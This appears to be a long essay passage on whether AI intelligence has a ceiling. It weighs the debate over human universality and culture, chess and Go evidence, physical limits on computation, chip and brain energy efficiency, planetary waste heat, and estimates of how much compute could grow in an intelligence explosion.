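It would be less of a coincidence for human intelligence to be near a ceiling if there were a threshold beyond which no higher kinds of thinking exist. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that there is. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that any mind could. The idea comes from computing. A simple calculator can do only the sums that its makers built in, but a machine with a few basic operations and enough memory can run any program that any other computer can run. More advanced computers differ only in speed and memory. Deutsch thinks that humans have crossed a similar threshold and chimpanzees have not. If so, an AI could differ from us only in speed and memory, and people can add both by using computers.

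The differences Deutsch allows could still be enormous. Suppose a chess program examines 10 million positions a second, and you follow the same instructions with pen and paper at one position a minute. You would need 19 years without sleep to do what the program does in a second.

Universality also doesn't guarantee efficiency. You could sort 20 numbered cards by trying every order until you found the right one, but there are about 2.4 billion billion orders. Or you could insert each card in its proper place among those already sorted, which takes at most 190 comparisons. Any universal computer can use either method, but only the second is practical. Similarly, one mind might find an explanation in a week that would take another a million years of wrong guesses. Deutsch could reply that a better method of thinking is a kind of knowledge, which people can learn. So the disagreement is partly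 about whether people could learn whatever makes a superior mind better at thinking.

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, argued in a series of posts in 2026 that intelligence has an upper bound. He defines it as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into general understanding, and compares improving it to making a ball rounder, where the gains become small once the ball is nearly round. He accepts that machines have faster processing and larger memories, but says that people can mostly get these from external tools. Tools might not be enough if the machines' advantage depended on holding a great deal in mind at once.

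The blogger Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, replies that writing 500 variables in a notebook doesn't let you think about all 500 together. You still have to consider a handful at a time, and you may miss a pattern that involves all of them. His example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which depend on how hundreds or thousands of components affect one another. Researchers had worked on the problem for decades with computers and other tools. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is also a tool that people built. But if it finds the pattern and no person can follow how, it is hard to say that it only gave its users more memory.

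Chollet has better evidence that people learn efficiently. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), which discusses his earlier paper, gives the example of a program OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2. The program needed 45,000 years of play, while professional players spend less than ten years learning the game. The comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently people learn, because they already know a great deal about the world when they start playing. Being much better than one program also doesn't show that people are near the upper bound. Theorists describe that bound with an ideal learner that considers every computable explanation of its observations and favours the simplest. No computer can carry out the full procedure, and nobody has measured how close people come to it.

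In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also doubt that human intelligence is a good model of generality. If people are specialists in the problems their ancestors faced, they could be close to a ceiling on some tasks, such as reading faces, and far from it on others.

### Is intelligence in the brain or in culture?

Chollet had already made a different argument in his November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He claimed that intelligence exists only in relation to a body, an environment and a set of problems. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have grown up without writing or mathematics and achieved little that we would recognise as intellectual work. Chollet argued that most of our problem-solving ability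 is in books, tools and institutions. If better brains were enough, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and mostly they don't. He concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body would probably do no better than a smart person today.

He also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats random guessing when you average over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this trivial and not a promising basis for claims about AI. Yudkowsky's reply explains why with coin tosses. Suppose you see the sequence heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, and so on. A statistical rule that only counts the results estimates the chance of heads at one third, but a person notices the pattern and predicts every toss correctly. The theorem gives equal weight to worlds where such patterns suddenly break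 and the person would do no better than anyone else. In our world patterns often continue, so some methods are more general than others.

In response to the argument about high IQs, Yudkowsky says that even the most brilliant people had brains of ordinary size and speed. We can't infer from their lives what a mind with a hundred times as much brain and a million times the speed could do. He also points out that an AI might need some experience of a new environment, but not much. If the AI took three days to learn to control an octopus's body, the delay would hardly matter.

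Chollet's claim about culture holds up better. Human brains have changed little in 10,000 years while human abilities have changed greatly, so knowledge and tools must account for most of the difference. *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026) similarly objects to comparing AI with an individual mind. *Limits to Learning*, an online essay that draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on culture, argues that data limits intelligence in both brains and machines.

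Human reliance on culture doesn't limit AI to the human level. Chimpanzees that live among people don't learn calculus, so the brain matters as well as culture. A language model also starts with much of human culture, because it trains on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and it can use many of the same tools as people. If culture explains most of what people can do, a system that absorbs more of it should have an advantage.

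In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different conclusion from the importance of culture. They argue that human ability depends more on tools and knowledge than on biology, and that AI is one of those tools. On this view, the fair comparison is between AI alone and people using AI, and the people might stay ahead indefinitely. They will only do so if they keep contributing something the AI lacks. For some years after computers overtook the best chess players, a strong player with a computer could beat the same computer alone. Today a person who overrules a top chess program usually makes its play worse.

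### How much do chess and Go prove?

In chess, the gap between programs and people is very large. Chess ratings predict results with the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the number of points by which the opponent's rating is higher. Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882 in 2014 is the highest rating that any person has reached, while the best programs are rated at about 3,600. With a gap of 700 points, a player as strong as Carlsen would expect fewer than 2 points from 100 games, counting a draw as half a point. The programs get their ratings mostly by playing one another, so this is only a rough estimate.

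The history of Go is more informative because it tests Chollet's claim about culture. Players built up knowledge of the game over more than two thousand years, and the DeepMind program AlphaGo learned from records of human games before it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. This suggests that the knowledge human culture had accumulated about Go was still well short of the ceiling. Yudkowsky argues that no person could have rediscovered the game alone and then beaten the masters, so the limits of human ability can't be a general guide to the limits of intelligence.

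Even so, in 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program. He used a strategy that another program had found, slowly surrounding a large group of his opponent's stones while making distracting moves elsewhere on the board. A beginner might have noticed the danger. So a program can be far better than people on average and still have weaknesses that people don't have.

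Board games also suit computers unusually well because the rules are exact, the result is clear, and a program can play millions of games against itself without harming anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor think chess misleads people about AI because human limitations, such as slow calculation, matter much less in most real work. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns more broadly that excellent performance on one type of task is no evidence of wide ability.

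The lesson also holds for some work outside games. Genewein and colleagues mention faster methods for multiplying large tables of numbers, useful in real computing, and hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs a computer can check. As in Go, the systems could test their work easily.

Many tasks can't be practiced quickly and safely. In a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare the program AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improved through repeated practice, but AlphaZero needed a few hours, while the cars took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. This is good evidence that AI may improve slowly in work where practice is dangerous or expensive, but not that improvement will stop at the human level, since people also have to learn such work from a limited number of attempts.

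## What physics allows a computer to do

However well an AI system learns, it has to run on a physical computer, and the laws of nature limit what any computer can do with a given amount of energy, matter and space. The most important of these limits for AI concerns heat.

### The heat of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer, who worked at IBM, argued that a computer must release heat whenever it erases information. The smallest possible amount for one bit, the Landauer limit, is

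E = k T ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvins, a warm room, this gives about 3 × 10^-21 joules. One joule, roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre, would be enough for about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures, according to Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*.

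Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, so its earlier value can't be recovered from the bit. But the basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so the information must go elsewhere. Either the computer has only moved it to another bit, or it has gone into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Some operations, such as NOT, avoid this heat because they lose no information. NOT swaps 0 and 1, so doing it again restores the original. AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it loses information when it outputs 0, which could come from any of three input pairs.

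Physicists in Lyon tested Landauer's principle in 2012, using the position of a microscopic bead in a laser trap to represent one bit. The more slowly they erased the bit, the closer the heat released came to Landauer's limit.

The limit applies to machines that reuse their memory. A computer with an endless supply of blank memory could keep writing without erasing anything, but Takahashi and Hayashi point out that preparing blank memory takes energy.

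Cooling the computer lowers the limit but doesn't save energy overall. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) reports on a superconducting memory bit that works at −269 °C and uses an estimated five times the limit for that temperature, though a reviewer disputed the estimate. The limit at −269 °C is about 70 times lower than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would need about 70 joules to pump one joule of heat from −269 °C up to room temperature. This cancels the gain, and real refrigerators need several times more energy.

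### Speed, memory and distance

Quantum mechanics limits how fast a computer can work. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least

t = h / 4E

to change into a clearly different state, where h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds). One joule therefore allows at most 6 × 10^33 operations a second. The computer has to contain this energy but doesn't have to use it up, so the bound is separate from Landauer's.

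Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. He used Einstein's E = mc^2 to treat the whole mass m of a computer as energy, and arrived at mc^2/h, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second for each kilogram. Critics objected that he had misinterpreted the quantum uncertainty relation between energy and time. Even so, his figure is only four times lower than the one Margolus and Levitin's theorem gives for the same mass.

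The Bekenstein bound, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981, limits how much information fits into a sphere of radius R that contains energy E:

I ≤ 2π R E / (ħ c ln 2)

Here I is the number of bits, c is the speed of light and ħ is h divided by 2π. Only a black hole would reach the bound, which is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits for one kilogram in a one-litre sphere.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 10 centimetres in one cycle of a 3-gigahertz processor. A computer the size of the Earth could do an enormous amount of work in total, but even if signals travelled along its surface at the speed of light, its most distant parts could exchange a question and an answer only about seven times a second. This delay would hardly affect work that divides into independent pieces, but it would greatly slow a chain of reasoning in which each step needed results from the other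 side of the planet.

### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) applies these limits to an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre laptop. If all its mass were available as energy for computing, it could do 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Splitting the work among more parts running in parallel would not raise the total, because each part would have less energy and run more slowly.

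Lloyd estimates the laptop's memory at about 10^31 bits by counting the possible states of radiation filling its one-litre volume. This is far below the Bekenstein bound, but the laptop would still be at about 590 million kelvins, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. The laptop would also have to get rid of its errors as heat. Even with only one error in 10 billion operations, it would give off about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the power of the Sun.

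Each bit in this laptop could flip about 10 billion times in the time light takes to cross the machine, so most of its parts would have to work independently. Lloyd considers compressing the laptop until this delay no longer matters, which would turn it into a black hole. It would compute at the same speed, but it would hold only about 4 × 10^16 bits and evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds. Whether anyone could read out the answer depends on unsolved questions in physics.

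He also describes a version made of ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, which could reach about 10^40 operations a second. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the laptop would release about 3 × 10^19 watts of heat, more than 150 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. So a computer that erases information will overheat long before it gets near the limits on speed or memory.

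### From erased bits to arithmetic

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note from a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, converts the Landauer limit into FLOP. The result depends on precision, the number of bits that the chip uses to store each number. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so at least 8 bits disappear. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps:

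3 × 10^20 erasures per joule / 10 erasures per FLOP = 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, does about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule at 16-bit precision and about twice as many at 8-bit. The Landauer figure is roughly 10 million times the 8-bit figure. Forethought uses 10^13 operations per joule for today's chips, which reduces the gap to a factor of about 3 million, but newer chips come close to that efficiency only at 4-bit precision. Differences in precision alone can change published efficiencies by almost a factor of ten.

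Ten erasures per operation is also optimistic, because it assumes a circuit that erases only the information it must, whereas most gates in an ordinary multiplier lose information.

### Why silicon stops short

Nearly all chips use CMOS, a technology for building circuits from silicon transistors. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that the transistors and wires will keep CMOS processors far less energy-efficient than the Landauer limit allows.

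A transistor has to protect its bit from random thermal motion. If the energy barrier between 0 and 1 were only as high as the Landauer limit, heat would keep flipping the bit, so a reliable barrier has to be about 10 to 100 times higher. Today's circuits lose most of this energy as heat every time they switch. A 4-bit multiplication also requires switching at least about 30 transistors, and perhaps 3,000 including the circuits that control the calculation.

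Wires probably waste even more. Charging and discharging a wire takes energy

E = C V^2

where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, which measures how much charge the wire takes per volt. Ho and colleagues' figures imply that a typical transistor has about 240 nanometres of wire. At 0.7 volts, each charge and discharge costs about 2.4 × 10^-17 joules, some 8,000 times the Landauer limit. Shorter wires and lower voltages would help, but the capacitance of a given length of wire has barely changed in 15 years. Below about 0.1 or 0.2 volts, transistors no longer switch off cleanly, and leaking current and errors cancel the savings.

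Ho and colleagues combined plausible ranges for all these quantities in a simulation. Their central estimate for the limit is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule at 4-bit precision. They divide this by 16 to compare it with the H100 at 16-bit precision, because the work of multiplying two numbers grows with the square of their length. The result is about 207 times the H100's efficiency. In their summary of the study, they give a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

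| | Precision | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| Limit of silicon, central estimate | 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 |
| Limit of silicon, central estimate | 8-bit | 1.2 × 10^15 |
| Limit of silicon, central estimate | 4-bit | 4.7 × 10^15 |
| Landauer limit, with 10 erasures per operation | 8-bit | 3 × 10^19 |

At 8-bit precision, the best silicon chip would still be about 25,000 times less efficient than the Landauer limit allows. Ho and colleagues cite a finding that the efficiency of graphics chips, the type used for AI, has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years.

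This limit applies only to the current computing paradigm, and the estimate deliberately excludes alternatives such as analogue chips, chips that compute with light and chips that process data inside their memory. Silicon chips are still improving. Lee (2026) reports in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* that IBM has demonstrated a chip up to 70 per cent more energy-efficient than the one it announced in 2021. A factor of 1.7 in five years is slower than the trend, though better chip design and lower-precision arithmetic also improve efficiency.

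### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid it, but its memory would fill up with intermediate results. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, found a solution. The computer does the calculation, copies the answer, and then runs every step backwards until its memory is back in its original state.

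Each step has to be reversible for this to work. An ordinary adder turns 3 and 5 into 8, and the 8 alone isn't enough to recover the 3 and the 5. A reversible adder could output 3 and 8, so that subtracting gives back the 5. Lloyd describes the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs and flips its third bit only if the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits, and any calculation can be built from such gates.

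Reversible logic could save energy long before a chip approaches the Landauer limit. An ordinary circuit charges its wires abruptly, then drains them and loses the energy as heat. An adiabatic circuit changes the voltage gradually and returns most of the energy to the power supply. But *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for designing such circuits, explains that the charge has a path back only if the circuit undoes its computation. An ordinary circuit that discards a bit therefore loses the full switching energy, which is thousands of times the Landauer limit. Undoing the computation requires extra steps and extra wires to carry intermediate results.

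It also takes time, because the energy lost in each operation is roughly proportional to the circuit's speed. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the British company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy by a factor of four. That is energy per second, because the chip does half as many operations and each takes half the energy. Two chips at half speed could then do the work of one at full speed with half the power.

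Reversible chips would be worth using only if they were much cheaper than current chips, or if power were much harder to get. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. At those prices, a company that bought a second chip to halve its electricity use would spend $30,000 to save $1,500.

Reversible computers probably have a physical limit too. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that Earley showed in 2022 that they must still give off some heat, though much less than conventional computers.

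The technology is at an early stage. According to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), a US government advisory group recommended reversible logic in 1984, and about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips since. Vaire said in May 2025 that its components could halve the electricity used for many computations, but nobody had independently verified this when Kahn (2025) reported it. Vaire's Ice River chip, tested that August, used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip on the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

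The result is encouraging, but Earley told eeNews Europe that Vaire deliberately kept the logic on its first chip simple, with adders and circuits that shift bits. An AI chip is much more complicated. Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, describes the company's early chips as proofs of concept, and t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) calls the technology promising but says it needs further demonstrations.

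### Is the brain already near the limit?

A brain has roughly 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons. If each passes on about one signal a second, the brain's 20 watts come to 2 × 10^-13 joules per signal, some 70 million times the Landauer limit. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI, argued in his 2022 essay *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know* that the brain is close to the best that a practical computer of its kind could do, and that comparing it with the Landauer limit misleadingly makes it look extremely wasteful.

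Part of his case is that a synapse does more than flip a bit. It multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection and represents the result as a number of molecules. A count of N molecules varies randomly by about √N, so an accuracy of 1 per cent takes about 10,000 of them. If each molecule needs about 50 times the Landauer limit in energy to be reliable against thermal noise, the total is already 500,000 times the limit.

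The other part concerns wiring. Cannell treated a wire as a row of tiny segments, each about a nanometre long, and argued that a signal must overcome thermal noise in every segment. Even if the signal used only the Landauer limit of energy per nanometre, sending a bit one millimetre would take a million times that limit. The brain uses much of its energy to send signals, so on this model engineers could not do the same work with much less energy. Cannell used the argument against Yudkowsky's expectation that AI could soon become vastly more efficient than brains.

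Yudkowsky replied that nerve signalling could hardly be near a thermodynamic limit, because a single signal moves thousands of molecules and charged atoms that the cell then has to pump back. Cannell's point about accuracy is a partial answer, but only if synapses need that much accuracy.

Other critics of the wiring model, including a pseudonymous author in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), argued that the energy lost in a wire depends on its design and that no law of physics sets a minimum loss per nanometre. Optical fibre supports their argument. On Cannell's model, sending one bit a kilometre would take at least 3 × 10^-9 joules, but a pulse of a thousand infrared photons, enough for a sensitive receiver, carries about 10^-16 joules. About 95 per cent of the photons survive the trip.

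Cannell can fairly reply that optical fibres are much thicker than most nerve fibres, so a brain's worth of them wouldn't fit in a skull, but a data centre doesn't have to be that small. His argument is more convincing as a paradigm limit on dense machines that use very thin wires and erase information as they compute.

Even machines of that kind may have room to improve. Ho and colleagues include the energy used by wires, and their central estimate is that silicon could perform about 900 times as many operations per joule as the brain, if one synaptic signal counts as one 4-bit operation. If the brain sends ten times as many signals a second as assumed, the advantage falls to about 90 times. It would shrink further if each signal counted as several operations, and nobody knows how many operations a signal is equivalent to.

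### The heat that a planet can lose

Nearly all the energy that computers use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The power it radiates is

P = σ A T^4

where σ is a constant (5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power), A is the Earth's surface area and T is its temperature. If people keep releasing more heat, the Earth has to get hotter until it radiates as much as it receives. Energy use on Earth therefore has a ceiling, even if fusion power makes fuel almost unlimited.

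Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C. They start from present world energy use of 633 billion billion joules a year, or about 20 trillion watts, which is about one six-thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. To reach that temperature, energy use would have to grow to about 22,000 times its present level. Steady exponential growth would take 1,000 years to get there at 1 per cent a year, 333 years at 3 per cent and 67 years at 15 per cent.

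The 67-year figure depends on the very strong assumption that all the energy people use will grow by 15 per cent a year, which is Nachtrieb and Smith's figure for the recent growth of AI's electricity use. They estimate that AI used only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. If AI's use alone grew by 15 per cent a year from there, it would take a little over a century to produce the same heat. They also say that several things could slow growth much earlier, including higher electricity prices, more efficient computers and a shortage of training data.

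However, waste heat would cause serious problems on Earth long before it boiled the oceans. By the same formula, it would warm the planet by 1 °C when energy use reached about 100 times today's level, and feedbacks such as extra water vapour would lower that threshold. Energy use would reach 100 times today's level in about 150 years if it grew by 3 per cent a year, or in about 30 years at 15 per cent.

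The source of the energy also matters, because solar and wind power redirect heat that the Earth already receives, whereas fossil fuels and nuclear power add new heat (Zhu and Zhu, 2026, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*). But even perfect solar panels that caught all the sunlight reaching the Earth would supply only about 8,600 times present energy use.

Zhu and Zhu expect heat to become the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades if computation keeps growing exponentially. That seems too early. AI's electricity use in 2024 was less than a millionth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and people would have to build thousands of times as many power stations and data centres before its heat mattered to the whole planet.

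Moving data centres into orbit would keep their heat away from the Earth, but cooling them would still be difficult because heat can escape through a vacuum only as radiation. At 27 °C, a data centre that used a billion watts would need more than a square kilometre of panels radiating from both sides.

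## How much room is left, in powers of ten

Forethought converted the Landauer limit into FLOP as part of a larger estimate of how much effective compute could grow before reaching physical limits. Growth could come from better software, from chips that do more operations per joule, or from making and powering more chips. These gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
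|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 | 12 |
| Better chips, up to the Landauer limit | about 6 | 18 |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | about 5 | 23 |
| More chips, with all the Sun's output | about 9 more | 32 |

Forethought has limited confidence in its methods, and it leaves out regulation and other human constraints because physical limits are easier to analyse. If effective compute somehow kept growing by about one order of magnitude a year, the software figure alone would equal 12 years of growth.

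The running totals correspond to stages in an "intelligence explosion", very fast progress driven by AI systems that improve AI. Such systems could first improve software, which needs no new hardware, then design better chips, and finally build factories. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates the room for software at about 13 orders of magnitude in its summary and about 12 in its main text, so the figures are approximate.

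### Where the 12 orders for software come from

Nobody knows a formula that limits software the way Landauer's limits chips, so Forethought uses the human brain as a reference point. It assumes that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, which gives

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

for everything a person learns by the age of 30. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 10,000 of them at full speed could do the same amount of computation in about 28 hours.

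Forethought compares human learning with the training of a hypothetical GPT-6, which it described before OpenAI used the name. It expected the model to take 10^29 FLOP to train, assuming GPT-6 would be as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was of GPT-2. If the model's operations were as useful as the brain's, it would have needed 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn. The brain shows that more efficient learning is physically possible, so training methods would have room to improve by at least 5 orders of magnitude.

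The brain probably isn't the most efficient learner possible either, so Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. That brings the total to between 9 and 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

### Learning more efficiently than a brain

The extra 4 to 10 orders of magnitude come from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), which lists seven ways to improve on human learning.

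| Improvement | Reason | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| More data | By the standards of language models, a brain has far too little experience for its size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More relevant data | Even an expert spends at most 8 hours a day learning the subject | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | Ordinary teaching is much worse than the best possible | 3 to 300 times |
| Fewer biological constraints | Signals are slow, and each synapse adjusts using only local information | 3 to 100 times |
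| Combining human strengths | People differ, and one system could have all the advantages | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | Evolution searches blindly, and its designs must fit in the genome | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication | Copies of an AI could share their internal states instead of talking | 3 to 10 times |

The low figures multiply to about 7,000, or roughly 4 orders of magnitude, and the high ones to about 90 trillion, or 14. Davidson and Houlden reduce the 14 to 10 because it seems extremely high and because they may have counted some gains twice. For example, a learning algorithm might be better partly because it escapes the biological constraints.

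The largest gain, from more data, is also the most doubtful. The estimate relies on Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study of language models, which found that developers get the most from their compute if they train on about 20 fragments of text per parameter. Suppose that each of the brain's 10^14 synapses is a parameter and that a person has one experience a second. A brain then gets about 10^9 experiences in 30 years, but it would need 2 × 10^15 to match the Chinchilla ratio. According to a calculation that Davidson and Houlden cite, a smaller model trained on more data could perform as well as the brain while using 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute.

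Taken literally, this is hard to believe. If we start from 10^24 FLOP, it implies that about 3 × 10^19 FLOP would be enough to train a language model as good as a brain. Developers reached that amount around 2018, and their models were nowhere near as good as a brain. Brains evidently get much more from each experience than language models do, so we can learn little about brains from a rule about language models. Davidson and Houlden concede that the ideal balance for a brain could be completely different. More experience would probably still help, but nobody has a good way to calculate how much.

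When Davidson and Houlden describe 10 orders of magnitude of improvement on the brain, they mean that, with the amount of compute held fixed, the best possible software could produce a system as capable as the brain's methods would produce with ten billion times as much. The figure can't mean that a system could learn everything a person learns using only 10^14 FLOP, which is what a brain does in a tenth of a second. Nobody could run the larger training for comparison, so there is no direct way to check the figure.

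Most of the other gains are guesses. In an online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson said he had asked various people how far efficiency could improve beyond the brain's and had others review the answers. He agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in the paper.

### How much does a brain compute?

The estimate of 10^15 FLOP a second could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* The method he trusts most adds up the computation needed to imitate the brain's parts. For example, if imitating one synaptic signal takes 10 FLOP, imitating the brain's roughly 10^14 signals a second takes 10^15 FLOP a second. Different assumptions led him to a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP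 a second.

Another method starts with a part of the brain whose work machines can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up. Carlsmith gives this less weight because the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain. The brain's energy use provides an upper bound. At the Landauer limit, 20 watts could power about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second. Carlsmith gives a probability of under 10 per cent that matching a brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP a second, though he doesn't think the energy argument is airtight.

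The next table shows how the choice affects the first step of the software estimate. A negative gap means the model used less computation to learn than a person does. The last column uses the largest training run with a good public estimate.

| Brain, FLOP per second | 30 years of learning, FLOP | Gap for a 10^29 FLOP model | Gap for a 5 × 10^26 FLOP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 7 orders | 4.7 orders |
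| 10^15 | 10^24 | 5 orders | 2.7 orders |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 3 orders | 0.7 orders |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | −1 order | −3.3 orders |

Carlsmith thinks 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not to be enough for a machine to do what a brain does, given the right software. He does not claim the brain is "equivalent" to a computer of that speed, because a machine that works differently might do the same tasks with less computation. In that case, software would have more room to improve than the comparison suggests. His estimates also assume enough memory and fast enough connections, without which many of the operations would be wasted.

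### Should evolution count as training?

One reasonable objection is that 10^24 FLOP covers only the last stage of a person's training. A language model starts with random parameters, but evolution has shaped a baby's brain over hundreds of millions of years.

In her 2020 *Bio Anchors* report, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10^41 FLOP in total. If all of that counted as a person's training, a model trained with 10^29 FLOP would be 12 orders of magnitude more efficient than a person, instead of 5 orders less efficient. The brain would then be no evidence that training could become more efficient.

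This goes too far, because very little of that computation reaches the baby. Animals pass on their genes but not what they learned. Davidson and Houlden put the information in the human genome at no more than about 10^9 bits, or one bit for every 100,000 synapses. That is too little to store the settings of a trained brain, but enough for a method of learning and inductive biases, which may replace a great deal of experience. AI models also inherit the results of earlier work, since developers start from the transformer and from training recipes that took years of experiments. The 10^29 figure doesn't include those experiments.

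If engineers could work out the brain's learning method, they could build it into every later model without repeating evolution's computation. But if finding such a method required a search as large as evolution's, the more efficient software would be possible yet out of reach. So evolution is a stronger reason to doubt that people can close the gap quickly than to doubt that the gap exists.

### What actual training runs imply

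The 10^29 figure was a forecast, and no published estimate for a finished model comes close to it. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated this from what it knew about the previous model, Grok 3, and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up, which gave 246 million hours of H100 time.

With Grok 4 in place of the forecast, the gap between AI and human learning is

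5 × 10^26 / 10^24 = 500

or 2.7 orders of magnitude. Adding the same 4 to 10 orders as before gives 6.7 to 12.7, with a midpoint of about 10 instead of 12. Newer models have probably used more. Vladimir Nesov, in *Model Size Scaling in 2023–2031*, guesses 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a leading 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, which would make the gap 3.1 orders. He doesn't expect a run of about 2 × 10^29 until 2031.

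The forecast wasn't unreasonable, since Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that chip supply could allow runs of 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP by 2030. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the slower growth to a chip shortage and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve performance.

The meaning of the smaller gap depends on how capable the model is. If a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP matched human experts in everything, developers would have reached that level with 1/200 of the compute Forethought expected. Software would have less room left to improve only because it had already improved so much. If the model falls short of human experts, the division doesn't measure efficiency, because the two amounts of compute don't produce the same level of ability.

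In that case, the gap for the first AI that really matches people could still be 5 orders of magnitude or more. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* cites a median estimate of 10^35 FLOP for training human-level AI, also from *Bio Anchors*, which would make the gap 11 orders. Oddly, by this method, the harder human-level AI is to train, the more room there is for better software. Davidson and Houlden use 10^28 FLOP for an AI that can do all the work of AI researchers, and put the gap anywhere from 2 to 6 orders. Changing this first gap doesn't affect the other 4 to 10 orders, because those are measured from the efficiency of human learning.

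The size of the gap also depends on whether one counts computation or data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million fragments of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. The models' total is at least 50,000 times larger, a gap of 4.7 orders of magnitude, even for models whose gap in computation is only about 3 orders. But people also learn from what they see and touch, and a model learns far more facts and languages than any person, so neither comparison is quite fair.

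### How many more chips could people power?

Forethought measures the room for more chips by the energy available to run them. It has already counted improvements in operations per joule, so the remaining growth depends on how many joules AI gets. Data centres use 1 to 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, by its figures, and 10 to 20 per cent of data centres serve AI. AI's share is therefore about 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, and it could perhaps grow 100-fold, to between 10 and 30 per cent. Solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000 times. Together,

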